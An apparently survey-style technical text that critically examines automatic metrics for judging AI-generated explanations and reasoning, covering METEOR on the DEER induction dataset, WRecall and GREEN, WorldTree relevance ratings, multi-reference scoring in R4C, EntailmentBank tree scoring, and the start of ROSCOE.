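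Reference-based metrics matched raters' preferences no better than they matched validity ratings. On αNLG, raters preferred GPT-4's explanations to those of a GPT-2 XL model trained with ordinary supervised learning by 67% to 13%. BERTScore was almost the same for both models (92.49 for GPT-4 and 92.45 for GPT-2 XL), and SacreBLEU was higher for GPT-2 XL (6.35 against 6.04). METEOR was clearly higher for GPT-4 (41.58 against 37.13). On Sen-Making, another commonsense dataset, raters preferred GPT-4 by 47% to 12%, but BERTScore, ROUGE and SacreBLEU were all higher for GPT-2 XL. The metric results for the two parts of UNcommonsense are unusable, because the published tables for un-RocStories and un-SocialIQA contain identical numbers.

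## Inducing a general rule from facts: the DEER dataset

In ART and UNcommonsense, a system explains one particular event. In induction it has to state a general rule, and the range of acceptable answers may be even wider because the system must also decide how far to generalize. Yang and colleagues built the DEER dataset for this task and labelled a set of machine-written rules by hand, so the rules' automatic scores can be compared with human judgment.

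### Facts and rules

DEER contains 1,200 rule-fact pairs. The first author wrote 200 rules about zoology, botany, geology, astronomy, history and physics, then searched the web for six supporting facts per rule. Three are paragraphs, and the other three are the core sentences of those paragraphs. In one example, the Venus flytrap catches insects with a structure at the ends of its leaves, pitcher plants drown their prey in deep cavities, and sundews snare insects with sticky glands. The reference rule is "If a plant is carnivorous, then it probably has a trapping structure."

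Every rule fits one of four templates, such as "If …, then …" or "There exists …, which …". Four graduate students checked whether each fact contained enough information to induce its rule and approved 95.5% of the fact-rule pairs. This check shows only that the reference rule is a possible conclusion.

Yang and colleagues also give an example in which several rules fit. From facts about cats and dogs being good companions for people, one could conclude that mammals are good companions, that domesticated animals are, or that four-legged animals are. If the reference is "Mammals are good companions of humans", then "Domesticated animals are good companions of humans" scores 0.82 by the METEOR formula given earlier. "Insects are good companions of humans" scores 0.83, although the facts do not support it.

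### Four criteria for an induced rule

Yang and colleagues made a second dataset, DEERLET, for the human labels. GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, generated rules from DEER's facts, and the first author labelled 846 of these rules on four criteria. Three criteria come from the philosophy of induction, and the fourth screens out malformed output.

| Criterion | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
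|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the facts | Relevant and fully consistent | Adds something new that fits the facts and common sense | Contradicts the facts, is irrelevant to them or adds something plainly wrong |
| Truth | True | True most of the time | False, or true only occasionally |
| Generality | More general than the facts, or clearly meant to be | Copies a part of the facts that is already very general, or even people would struggle to generalize | Could easily have been more general, or is irrelevant |
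| Non-triviality | (not used) | Any other rule | An incomplete sentence, or one whose second half repeats the first |

The criteria are separate because a rule can meet one and fail another. For example, "the Earth rotates" and "the Earth is the king of the universe" are both more general than the fact that the Sun rises and sets every day, but the second fails only the truth criterion.

The truth criterion also makes DEERLET stricter than an ordinary human validity rating. The rule that all swans are white would lose points no matter how many white swans the facts described, so a grader needs knowledge of the world as well as the given facts.

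None of the four criteria refers to the reference rule or can be judged from shared words alone. Yang and colleagues tried to predict the labels from the overlap between a rule and its facts using TF-IDF, which measures shared vocabulary and gives rare words more weight, but it performed best when set to accept every rule.

The criteria leave gaps. When Yang and colleagues read 100 rules that had passed automatic versions of all four checks, they found some that were correct but uninformative, such as a rule that green land probably contains forests. Others were true only under a condition that the rule left out, such as "if a wire moves, then it might induce voltage in the conductor", which requires a magnetic field. The criteria also do not favor simple rules over complicated ones, although some later benchmarks do.

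### How closely METEOR and BLEU follow the labels

To test the metrics, Yang and colleagues scaled each rule's four labels to between 0 and 1 and multiplied them. A rule that fails any criterion gets 0, a perfect rule gets 1, and the only other possible scores are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. They correlated this human score with each rule's similarity to its reference. The correlation was 0.29 for METEOR and 0.24 for BLEU, so they chose METEOR.

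Squaring the correlation between two sets of scores gives the share of the variation in one that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. METEOR's correlation with human scores is 0.29, so it accounts for about 8% of their variation ($0.29^2 = 0.084$), and BLEU accounts for about 6%. If METEOR and human scores both followed a bell curve, METEOR would give the better of two random rules the higher score about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

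Yang and colleagues point out that 0.29 is statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.0000045. That makes a true correlation of zero very unlikely, but says nothing about whether the correlation is large enough to be useful. (Their p-value for BLEU, $1.17 \times 10^{-72}$, is probably a misprint, since a weaker correlation on the same rules cannot be more significant.)

The DEER paper calls METEOR's correlation of 0.29 with human ratings relatively high because the figure is typically only 0.14 to 0.19 in research on dialogue systems. Those numbers come from *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016), where METEOR's correlation was 0.19 on Twitter conversations and 0.14 on technical support chats. Neither figure was significant at the 5% level, so the comparison is with a task where METEOR may not work at all. In the same study, a version of BLEU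 that uses one- and two-word sequences reached 0.39 on the Twitter data. Liu and colleagues concluded that researchers should move away from these metrics.

A better reference point would be how well two people agree. When Liu and colleagues split their judges into two groups, the groups' ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.95. DEERLET has no such figure because one person assigned all the labels. That also makes the 0.29 uncertain. Random errors by the annotator would lower it, but the annotator had also written the reference rules and may have rated similar rules more generously, which would raise it.

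### Deriving WRecall and GREEN

Yang and colleagues used METEOR to evaluate a system called CoLM (chain-of-language-models). In CoLM, GPT-J proposes many rules, and four classifiers, also built on GPT-J, each check one of the criteria and discard the rules that fail it. In one version, the classifiers only get a prompt with examples. In the other, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) them on DEERLET's labels.

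The average METEOR score of the surviving rules serves as a stand-in for precision, the share of surviving rules that are good. A filter could score well by keeping one safe rule and discarding the rest, so Yang and colleagues also wanted a stand-in for recall, the share of good rules that survive. They had no human labels to show which rules were good, so they assumed that a rule with a higher METEOR score is more likely to be good, and defended this assumption with the correlation of 0.29.

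Their metric, WRecall (weighted recall), sorts all proposed rules by METEOR score and divides them into ten equal blocks, from the highest-scoring tenth to the lowest. For each block $i$, $r_i$ is the share of its rules that the filter keeps. The weights $w_i$ fall in steps of ten:

$$\mathrm{WRecall} = \frac{\sum_{i=0}^{9} w_i r_i + 125}{250}, \qquad w = (45, 35, 25, 15, 5, -5, -15, -25, -35, -45)$$

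The positive weights add up to 125 and the negative ones to −125, so the formula always gives a value from 0 to 1. A filter that keeps only the top five blocks scores 1.

A system that filters nothing has $r_i = 1$ in every block, so its weighted sum is zero and its WRecall is $125/250 = 0.5$, regardless of how good its rules are. A filter that discards every rule also scores 0.5, and one that discards rules at random scores 0.5 on average.

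Two filters can have the same WRecall but very different ordinary recall. Suppose the good rules are the top half by METEOR. A filter that keeps only the best tenth then has a recall of 20%, while one that discards only the worst tenth has a recall of 100%. Both have a WRecall of $(45 + 125)/250 = 0.68$.

What WRecall measures is how far a filter agrees with METEOR. Because the weights fall in equal steps, the formula can be rewritten as

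$$\mathrm{WRecall} \approx 0.5 + 1.15\, c\, \sqrt{k(1-k)}$$

where $k$ is the share of all rules that the filter keeps and $c$ is the correlation between its decisions (1 for keep, 0 for discard) and the rules' METEOR ranks. This shows the circularity in numbers. Imagine a perfect filter that keeps exactly the rules a person would accept, which is 45% of GPT-J's output. If the correlation of 0.29 holds here too, its WRecall is only about 0.67, slightly less than that of the crude filter that keeps the top tenth by METEOR. A good rule in unusual words usually lands in a low block, so the perfect filter loses points for keeping it.

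GREEN combines the two metrics as a geometric mean:

$$\mathrm{GREEN} = \sqrt{\mathrm{METEOR} \times \mathrm{WRecall}}$$

For GPT-J without a filter, METEOR is 25.28 on a scale of 0 to 100 and WRecall is 0.50, so GREEN is $\sqrt{25.28 \times 0.50} = 3.56$. Yang and colleagues chose a geometric mean because the two metrics have different scales. Rescaling METEOR then multiplies every system's GREEN score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. But since WRecall depends on METEOR, errors in METEOR affect GREEN twice.

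### What filtering does to the scores

The table compares the automatic scores with precision and recall based on the human labels. The first row is a baseline that fills the templates with random phrases from the facts.

| System | METEOR | WRecall | GREEN | Human precision (%) | Human recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrases | 11.20 | 0.50 | 2.37 | 9.0 | 100 |
| GPT-J, no filter | 25.28 | 0.50 | 3.56 | 45.0 | 100 |
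| All four filters, prompted | 26.44 | 0.54 | 3.78 | 48.1 | 72.2 |
| Consistency filter only, fine-tuned | 25.69 | 0.54 | 3.71 | 59.8 | 71.1 |
| All four filters, fine-tuned | 27.32 | 0.62 | 4.11 | 70.0 | 54.4 |

METEOR clearly separates GPT-J from random phrases, but it barely reflects the improvement from fine-tuned filtering, which raises precision from 45% to 70% and METEOR only from 25.28 to 27.32. The consistency filter is an even clearer case. Moving from prompting alone to fine-tuning raised its precision from 45.9% to 59.8% but its METEOR score only from 25.68 to 25.69.

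The weak correlation explains why. When 45% of the rules are good and METEOR's correlation with goodness is 0.29, even a filter that kept only the good rules would raise the average METEOR score by only about a third of a standard deviation.

WRecall can rise when actual recall falls. Of DEERLET's 200 test rules, 90 are good by the human labels. The four fine-tuned filters kept 70 rules, 49 of them good, and discarded the other 41 good ones. Recall measured against the human labels fell from 100% to 54.4%, but WRecall rose from 0.50 to 0.62 because the discarded rules tended to have low METEOR scores.

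The automatic scores also rank two of the systems in the wrong order. The four prompted filters kept 65 good rules and 70 bad ones. The fine-tuned consistency filter kept 64 good rules and only 43 bad ones, which almost anyone would prefer, but METEOR and GREEN are both higher for the prompted filters.

Yang and colleagues argue that precision matters much more than recall because GPT-J can easily generate as many rules as needed. This reasonably justifies losing 41 good rules, though they leave open whether strict filters might remove certain kinds of rule altogether. The argument doesn't defend the use of METEOR, which is supposed to track precision.

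### Are imperfect metrics better than none?

Yang and colleagues argue that induction is hard to score automatically because a problem can have several valid conclusions, and because harder problems need long sentences, which BLEU and METEOR handle poorly. They don't think researchers should avoid the task for these reasons. They always prefer human evaluation, but they note that automatic metrics are fast and can give some insight during early experiments. They add that dialogue researchers still use METEOR and BLEU, and that Bhagavatula and colleagues used them for abduction.

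The last point is weak, since a metric's popularity is no evidence that it works, and the metrics also misordered similar systems on ART. The argument from speed is stronger, because METEOR runs quickly and a researcher using it would have correctly concluded that GPT-J is better than random phrases.

*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) studies a method that uses an automatic metric to make an average of human ratings more precise without biasing it. The paper proves that no other unbiased method does better in the worst case. The fraction of human ratings saved equals the square of the metric's correlation with those ratings. At a correlation of 0.29, the saving is about 8%, so a researcher who needed 1,000 ratings would still need about 916. In practice, the method saved 7–13% on summaries and answers to questions.

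Their data also show that such a metric errs mostly by giving good answers low scores. On a question-answering dataset, raters judged 1,100 distinct answers correct, but 815 of these had a ROUGE-L score below 0.5. A high score was still a fairly reliable sign of a good answer, since only 19 of the 355 incorrect answers scored above 0.5. Chaganty and colleagues also recall a summarization competition in which developers tuned their systems until their ROUGE scores matched those of human summaries, although human ratings had hardly improved.

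Yang and colleagues use automatic metrics for more than early experiments, reporting only METEOR and GREEN in their analyses of rule types, topics and model sizes. They conclude that the system does much worse on physics (20.67) than on astronomy (35.33), and suggest that physics rules demand more abstraction and look less like the facts. But when a good rule looks unlike the facts, a system also has more chances to word it differently from the reference, so part of the gap could come from the metric. GPT-J also scores higher on "There exists …, which …" rules (32.03) than on "If …, then …" rules (23.05), but the random baseline, which does no reasoning, has a similar gap (17.45 against 9.87).

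METEOR is still in use on DEER. Wang and Lei (2026), in *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to improve three models' reasoning by adjusting their internal activity while they wrote. They scored induction using METEOR against DEER's references, and their best method raised the score from 26.36 to 27.55 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.68 to 18.52 for GPT-OSS-20B. Wang and Lei call the gains modest but consistent. If these scores measured reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in 2025, would be much worse at induction than GPT-J, a 2021 model that scored 25.28. The two experiments differ in set-up, and a difference in style is a more likely explanation than worse reasoning. Averaging over five sampled answers, instead of always taking the most likely next word, raised GPT-OSS-20B's score to 22.91 without adjusting its internal activity, more than three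 times the gain from Wang and Lei's best method.

### Matching the meaning of a rule

More recent work mostly replaces word matching with an LLM judge that compares meanings. This suits experiments in which the researchers invent a hidden rule, because the judge can then compare the model's answer with the true one. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) has models infer the secret rules of games from records of play. GPT-4o then judges three times whether the inferred rule has the same logic as the real one, and the majority verdict is used.

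*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) uses a similar judge for rules in text games, with scores of 0, 1 or 2. Two people also scored 99 of those answers. They agreed with each other at 0.795 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, and the judge agreed with them at 0.84 and 0.79. The experiment also measures how efficiently a model plays, which, like running a rule as a program, avoids judging how the model worded the rule.

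Real rules are harder to score because nobody wrote them in advance. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Legal Rule Induction*, gave models groups of five to ten Chinese court cases and asked for the legal rules behind them. They rejected BLEU and ROUGE because one rule can have many wordings, and had a language model judge whether two rules are logically equivalent. Each group of cases has an average of about five reference rules, and each rule must apply to more than half of the cases. A model can therefore get credit for several different valid rules, but a sound rule missing from the list still counts as an error.

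### From rules to scientific hypotheses

Zonglin Yang, DEER's first author, has since turned to scientific hypotheses, where the reference is usually the hypothesis of a published paper. *MOOSE-Chem* (2024) has a language model rate how well a generated chemistry hypothesis matches the published one, and *MAIL* (2026), from another project, uses the same kind of "matched score", from 0 to 5. The scores depend on the judge. In *MOOSE-Chem*, the system's best hypothesis per problem averaged 4.47 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge and 3.69 with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The system beat its predecessor on best hypotheses with both judges. On the average of all hypotheses, it scored higher than its predecessor with Claude (3.70 against 3.56) but lower with Gemini (2.44 against 2.69).

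Later versions split the reference into parts. In *MOOSE-Chem2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a judge gives each chemical component of the reference 0 to 3 points for how well the output recovers it. The best method earned 23.0% of the possible points. Two doctoral students in chemistry also ranked the methods' hypotheses. They preferred the best method to its closest rival in 74.5% of cases, while an LLM judge did so in 53.4%. *MOOSE-Star* (Yang and Bing, 2026) awards up to four points each for recovering the reference's motivation, mechanism and methodology. GPT-5.4 scored highest, with 7.82 out of 12.

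These scores reward recall, so a long answer has more chances to match a point in the reference. In *MOOSE-Star*, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the two highest scores and wrote by far the longest hypotheses. Length isn't the only factor, since one small model scored higher after training even though its answers became shorter.

Splitting the reference into parts removes most of the trouble with wording, but a hypothesis that solves the problem in another way still scores low. Yang and Bing acknowledge a related difficulty in a task where the model must pick the paper that inspired a discovery, since some of the "wrong" papers might also have been valid inspirations. They keep the cited paper as the answer because the scientists say it influenced them. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) similarly treats the hypothesis that the experts pursued as the correct one.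 By that test, scores computed from a model's raw output probabilities ranked hypotheses better than prompted judges did.

Without a reference, a judge has to assess the hypothesis directly, as DEERLET's annotator did. *HypER* (2025) compared an LLM judge with experts on 15 hypotheses. The correlation was 0.53 for clarity and 0.57 for impact, but the rank correlation for feasibility was −0.08. With so few hypotheses, these figures are very uncertain.

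Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own recent preprints, and collected 25,139 sets of ratings. No LLM judge had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists on any dimension, which is little better than METEOR's 0.29 on DEER. The judges, among them DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated almost everything as fairly good, while the scientists marked weak ideas harshly. Scores based on word sequences or on an NLI model did no better than chance at choosing the more novel of two hypotheses. A small model trained on the scientists' preferences chose correctly 69% of the time in biology. For comparison, independent reviewers of conference papers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time.

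The scientists, too, rated a hypothesis as more feasible and more likely to be true the more it resembled their own. The DEERLET annotator had also written the references, so human ratings may still favor rules that resemble the references, even when the instructions never mention them.

Newer judges agree more closely with experts. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas from six systems without knowing which system had written each one. The average correlation between experts was 0.57. The correlation with the experts was 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.43 for a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. Agreement was lowest on soundness, both among the experts and between the experts and every judge. Soundness was also the only quality on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another.

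## Explaining the answers to science exam questions: WorldTree

A rule in DEER is a single sentence, but many explanations need to combine several facts. School science exams are a good source of problems that need such explanations, because the correct answer is already known and the system only has to show why it is correct. The system starts from the correct answer and looks for facts that lead to it, and usually more than one set of facts can explain the answer.

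### Facts from a shared collection

*WorldTree* (Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues, 2018) contains explanations for 1,680 questions from US elementary school science exams. Each explanation is a list of simple facts, such as "water is a kind of liquid", drawn from one shared collection. *WorldTree V2* (Xie, Thiem and colleagues) enlarged the dataset. Its questions need six facts on average and some need 16, while most datasets of this kind combine only two.

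Systems choose their facts from the same collection, so differences in wording matter much less than in ART or DEER. Differences in what an explanation includes matter more. One question in the 2018 paper asks what would best help a tree survive the heat of a forest fire, and the answer is thick bark. A science teacher only needs to hear that bark protects the tree. A fourth grader may also need to hear that thicker objects resist damage better, and a five-year-old may need to hear that fire harms living things and that a tree is a living thing.

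The annotators aimed for slightly more detail than a five-year-old would need, but the boundaries between levels of detail are fuzzy. Jansen and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that a question can have many correct explanations, which made it hard to measure agreement between annotators. They relied instead on four rounds of review, one of them by a second annotator. This made the explanations more consistent, but other explanations could still be correct.

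### A good explanation that scores zero

Jansen, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied how much this affects scores in *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*. In their earlier work, systems that seemed well designed had scored poorly against simple baselines, although many of the explanations looked convincing.

One question asks what will most likely happen when people clear trees from land, and the answer is soil erosion. The reference explanation has four facts: trees are plants, plants have roots, roots inhibit soil erosion, and removing an inhibitor lets a process happen. One system's explanation instead contained the facts that wind and water move soil in erosion, that tree roots reduce erosion, and that erosion increases with deforestation, plus two facts linking deforestation to cutting down trees. This explanation is good, but it scores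 zero because it shares no facts with the reference.

Jansen and colleagues measure the relevance and completeness of explanations. Relevance is the share of an explanation's facts that bear on the question. Completeness is whether the facts together lead from the question to the answer without a significant gap. Comparing an explanation with only one reference can underestimate both.

### 126,000 ratings by science teachers

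An obvious fix for the relevance score is to ask experts which other facts are relevant. WorldTree V2 has about 4,400 questions and 9,000 facts, so rating every combination would take about 40 million judgments. Jansen and colleagues had two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, each pick the 20 most promising facts per question, and added any reference facts that both had missed. Three teachers with 8 to 20 years of experience then rated the resulting 126,000 pairs of a question and a fact, two teachers per pair. The scale ran from 0 (irrelevant) through 1 (extra detail) and 2 (important) to 3 (core).

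The teachers rated 98.5% of the reference facts as relevant, so the references contain few mistakes. But they also found 80,600 relevant facts missing from the references, about 18 per question and nearly four times the number of reference facts.

The teachers gave the same rating 61% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, which is moderate agreement. In 88% of disagreements the ratings differed by one point, and the teachers said they differed mainly over where to draw the lines between categories. Jansen and colleagues averaged each pair of ratings and rounded up, so a fact counts as relevant if either teacher rated it above 0. The figure of 80,600 is therefore rather generous, but 43,600 of those facts have a final rating of 2 or 3, more than twice the number of facts in all the references.

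Jansen and colleagues then tested how the extra ratings change the results of systems that rank the whole collection of facts by relevance. They scored the systems by mean average precision, which is 1 if a system ranks every relevant fact above every irrelevant one. TFR-BERT is a version of BERT designed for ranking.

| System | Only reference facts count | Facts rated 1 or higher count | Facts rated 2 or higher count |
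|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| TFR-BERT | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Every score rises, and the choice of standard changes which system scores highest. TFR-BERT comes last against the references, first when facts rated 2 or higher count, and last when facts rated 1 also count. Jansen and colleagues conclude that a single reference can make comparisons between systems meaningless. However, TFR-BERT learned from the teachers' ratings and the other two systems learned from the references, so each system may do better on the standard it was trained on.

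The ratings soon became a standard for other researchers. *Textgraphs-15 Shared Task System Description* (Kalyan, 2021) describes an annual competition that switched that year from matching the single reference to ranking facts by the teachers' ratings. The new scoring gives the soil-erosion answer credit for its facts, but it doesn't test whether the facts form an explanation. A list of true and relevant facts about erosion could score well even if it never connected erosion to clearing trees.

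### Checking 50 questions by hand

To measure completeness automatically, Jansen and colleagues counted an explanation as complete if it contained every reference fact that the teachers had rated 2 or higher. They combined relevance and completeness into an F1 score, just as BERTScore combines precision and recall. (The formula in the paper omits the factor of 2, but the published scores for the hand-checked questions include it.)

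The comparison covered three systems. T5-UnifiedQA, a language model with 3 billion parameters, writes an explanation, and a program matches each sentence to the closest fact in the collection. TFR-BERT returns its eight highest-ranked facts. The schema system fills in hand-made templates for common types of explanation with facts that fit together. All three gave explanations averaging about eight facts, so differences in length could not affect the comparison much.

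People then judged each system's explanations for 50 questions. The first number in each cell is the automatic score and the second is the score from the human judgments.

| System | Relevance | Completeness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-UnifiedQA | 0.53 → 0.82 | 0.10 → 0.44 | 0.17 → 0.57 |
| TFR-BERT | 0.72 → 0.93 | 0.36 → 0.72 | 0.48 → 0.81 |
| Schemas | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.21 → 0.44 | 0.33 → 0.57 |

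Completeness at least doubled for every system and more than quadrupled for T5-UnifiedQA. The schema system scored almost twice as high as T5-UnifiedQA on automatic F1 (0.33 against 0.17), but both scored 0.57 by human judgment. TFR-BERT ranked first by both measures.

Fifty questions are too few to show that T5-UnifiedQA and the schema system are equally good, because the margin of error for the difference between their completeness scores is about 19 percentage points. But the gap in their automatic scores is probably not specific to these 50 questions, since the schema system also scored higher on completeness in a larger automatic test, 0.36 to 0.20.

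The human scores may be somewhat generous. One of the paper's authors made the first judgments of completeness, although a teacher's judgments agreed with them 89% of the time. People also fill small gaps from their own knowledge. An adult will accept that tree roots reduce erosion without reading that a tree is a plant, whereas the automatic check requires every important step in the reference.

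In one example from the paper where the check fails, the question asks which object generates waves that can travel through a vacuum, and the answer is a light bulb. The schema system produced an explanation with the facts that a light bulb generates visible light, that light is a wave and that electromagnetic waves can travel through a vacuum. It also included unnecessary facts, such as that a light bulb is part of a lamp. A person judged the explanation complete, but it got a poor automatic score because it contained only two of the four reference facts.

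The extra ratings did not fully fix the relevance scores either. The three systems used 327 facts that no teacher had rated, about two per explanation, and the automatic score counted them all as irrelevant. The teachers also said it was hard to judge a fact's relevance without seeing the rest of the explanation.

More generous relevance ratings may also reward long answers. In the automatic evaluation, combining the output of all three systems into lists averaging 30 facts gave the highest F1 score, 0.57, compared with 0.37 for TFR-BERT alone. A longer list is more likely to contain every important reference fact and loses little relevance when the teachers have rated so many facts relevant, but few people would want to read a 30-fact explanation of an elementary school question.

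### Would more references help?

Another remedy is to collect several complete explanations per question, score each answer against all of them and keep the best score, as METEOR and ROUGE do. Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019) tested this in *R4C* on questions that require combining information from more than one article, using three explanations per question from crowd workers. Each explanation is a set of short statements, each linking two things, such as "Malfunkshun is a rock band". The scoring program finds the best pairing between an answer's statements and those of each reference explanation, and compares the paired phrases letter by letter.

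Inoue and colleagues then scored explanations from qualified human workers for 100 questions. The average F1 score was 69.0 out of 100 with one reference, 73.2 with two and 75.6 with three.

The extra references helped mainly by covering different wordings. Scores for the names of things rose by 8.0 points, but scores for the relations between them rose by 14.5, because workers wrote "is in", "is a town in" or "is located in" for the same relation. Even with three references, human explanations lost about a quarter of the points. The third reference added 57% as much as the second, and if each further reference added 57% as much as the one before, the score would level off at about 79. Two gains are too few for a reliable forecast, but they suggest that a few more references would not bring human explanations to full marks.

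These explanations are also short. About two thirds have two statements, and only 9% have four or more. Even so, a question can have several valid two-fact explanations. *Learning to Explain* (Jhamtani and Clark, 2020) looked for them in science questions that originally had one reference each. A search program proposed up to ten pairs of facts per question, and three crowd workers judged whether each pair justified the answer. They approved about 26% of the 98,780 pairs, or 2.6 per question. One approved pair explains that static electricity can cause a forest fire because it causes sparks, and sparks can start a forest fire. For about a quarter of the questions, none of the proposed pairs was valid, so a search that proposes many pairs can still miss every valid one.

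The number of valid explanations grows quickly with their length. If each step can be made in three acceptable ways, independently of the others, an explanation with two steps has $3^2 = 9$ valid versions, one with six steps has $3^6 = 729$, and one with 16 steps has about 43 million. Three references would cover a third of the valid two-step versions but less than half a percent of the six-step ones.

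Real explanations are less regular than this, since some facts only make sense together, but the WorldTree ratings also suggest that a question can have many valid explanations. The average question has about 14 facts rated 2 or 3, and there are 3,003 ways to choose six of them. Most of these sets would leave a gap or include redundant facts, but even if only one in a hundred worked, there would be 30 valid explanations. Jansen and colleagues therefore think relevance could in principle be scored by rating every fact, but doubt that anyone could list every complete explanation. They expect collections of several references to work poorly for explanations longer than two or three facts, though they did not test this directly.

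### How EntailmentBank scores a proof tree

EntailmentBank reduces the number of valid answers by limiting the facts a system can use. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the dataset, for which trained annotators wrote 1,840 explanations as trees, mostly from WorldTree facts. The facts are the leaves, and each step combines two or more statements into a new one, called an intermediate conclusion, until the last step reaches the answer. The average tree has 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps.

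In Task 1, the system gets exactly the facts in the reference tree. In Task 2 it also gets 15 to 20 distracting facts, and in Task 3 it has to search the whole collection. The scoring treats the reference, or a reordering of it, as the only valid tree. Dalvi and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for the first two tasks because so few facts are available. For Task 3, they remove facts from the collection if they are similar to those in the reference, so that a system cannot easily build a different valid tree.

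The scoring program first matches each intermediate conclusion in the system's tree with one in the reference tree. It does this by comparing the sets of leaves, $A$ and $B$, on which the two conclusions rest, and choosing the match with the highest Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It then computes three F1 scores. The leaf score measures whether the tree uses the right facts. The step score counts a step as correct only if it combines exactly the same statements as the matching reference step. The intermediate score compares the wording of matched conclusions using BLEURT, the neural metric trained on human ratings, and accepts a conclusion if it scores above 0.28. A tree is correct overall only if all three scores are perfect.

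Dalvi and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.28 using sentence pairs they had labelled by hand. On 300 such pairs, BLEURT accepted 88% of the correct conclusions and rejected 80% of the wrong ones. This is much better than METEOR did on DEER, but the errors add up over a tree. If the errors are independent, a tree with two correct intermediate conclusions passes about 77% of the time ($0.88^2$), and one with five passes about 53%.

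The step score has a different weakness. Suppose the reference combines three facts in one step (a light bulb generates visible light, visible light is a kind of light, and light is a kind of wave) to conclude that a light bulb generates waves. A system might combine the first two facts to conclude that a light bulb generates light, then add the third to reach the same answer. Its leaf score is 100%, but its step score is 0 because neither of its steps combines the same statements as the reference step. The tree therefore counts as wrong, although it spells out the same reasoning in more detail.

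### Re-scoring the trees by hand

Dalvi and colleagues examined 50 trees that the program had marked as imperfect and found that about a quarter were valid. The most common reason was a different but equally good structure, as in the light bulb example. They also rated 50 randomly chosen trees from Task 1 by hand and accepted 58%, while the program had accepted 35.6% in the full test. With only 50 trees, the margin of error on the 58% is about 14 points, so people fairly clearly accept more trees than the program does, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

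In *METGEN*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had three students judge the trees that three systems produced for the same 100 questions. Dalvi and colleagues' EntailmentWriter writes the whole tree at once, and another version of it writes the tree in stages. The third system, METGEN, builds a tree with separate modules for different kinds of reasoning. The table shows the percentage of each system's trees that the students accepted as valid.

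| System | Task 1: program | Task 1: people | Task 2: program | Task 2: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter | 35 | 46 | 21 | 26 |
| EntailmentWriter, in stages | 35 | 47 | 25 | 35 |
| METGEN | 36 | 53 | 27 | 39 |

The students agreed well on whole trees (kappa 0.76), and they accepted more trees than the program did in every case. In Task 1 the program's scores for the systems were almost equal, but people preferred METGEN by six or seven points. On 100 questions, a lead of that size could be chance. METGEN's 13-point lead over the original EntailmentWriter in Task 2 is harder to attribute to chance.

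Automatic scoring also penalizes METGEN for combining only two statements at a time. In the test set, 26% of the reference trees contain a step that combines three or more, and the scoring program marks all of METGEN's trees for those questions as wrong, even if the reasoning is valid.

This complicates later comparisons. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (2022) describes NLProofS, a system that can combine any number of statements in a step. NLProofS has an overall score of 33.3% in Task 2, compared with 27.7% for METGEN, but METGEN's handicap could account for part of the difference. According to the paper, the scores ignore other valid trees, but this affects the leaf score less because valid trees for the same question often use the same facts.

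The program can also give bad reasoning a high score. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, a system drew an invalid conclusion from a distracting fact but got a perfect intermediate score of 1. The program had matched both the invalid conclusion and the final answer to the same reference statement, and it did not penalize the repeat. This helps explain why EntailmentWriter's intermediate score in Task 3 is 35.9% although its step score is only 7.4%. Hong and colleagues also found a bug in the official program, which gave full marks for intermediate conclusions when precision was perfect, even if some were missing. In Dalvi and colleagues' updated results, the largest EntailmentWriter model has perfect intermediate conclusions in 38.5% of Task 1 trees, down from 52.9% originally.

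Some newer graders keep a single reference but don't require an answer to match it. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a language model grades mathematical proofs using a reference solution and a marking scheme. Its instructions allow a proof to use a different method or different intermediate results if the reasoning is sound.

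## Scoring each step of a chain of reasoning: ROSCOE and SocREval

The EntailmentBank program checks every step of an explanation, but only against a reference tree written beforehand. Most step-by-step reasoning from language models has no such reference. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposed 18 scores for this situation, most of which compare a chain of reasoning only with the problem and with itself. SocREval (2023) instead uses GPT-4 to grade the whole chain.

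### ROSCOE's four families of scores

Every ROSCOE score runs from 0 to 1, and 1 is best.

| Family | Number of scores | What the scores compare |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic alignment | 10 | Single steps or words with the sentences of the problem, or with a reference chain |
| Semantic similarity | 3 | The whole chain with the problem or a reference, and each step with earlier steps |
| Logical inference | 2 | Pairs of sentences, using an NLI model that looks for contradictions |
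| Language coherence | 3 | The chain's wording with what GPT-2 and a grammar classifier treat as normal English |

The first family relies on step alignment. ROSCOE turns each step $h_i$ and each sentence $s_j$ of the problem into an embedding, finds the sentence most similar to the step, and rescales the cosine similarity to between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1+\max_{j}\cos(h_i, s_j)}{2}$$

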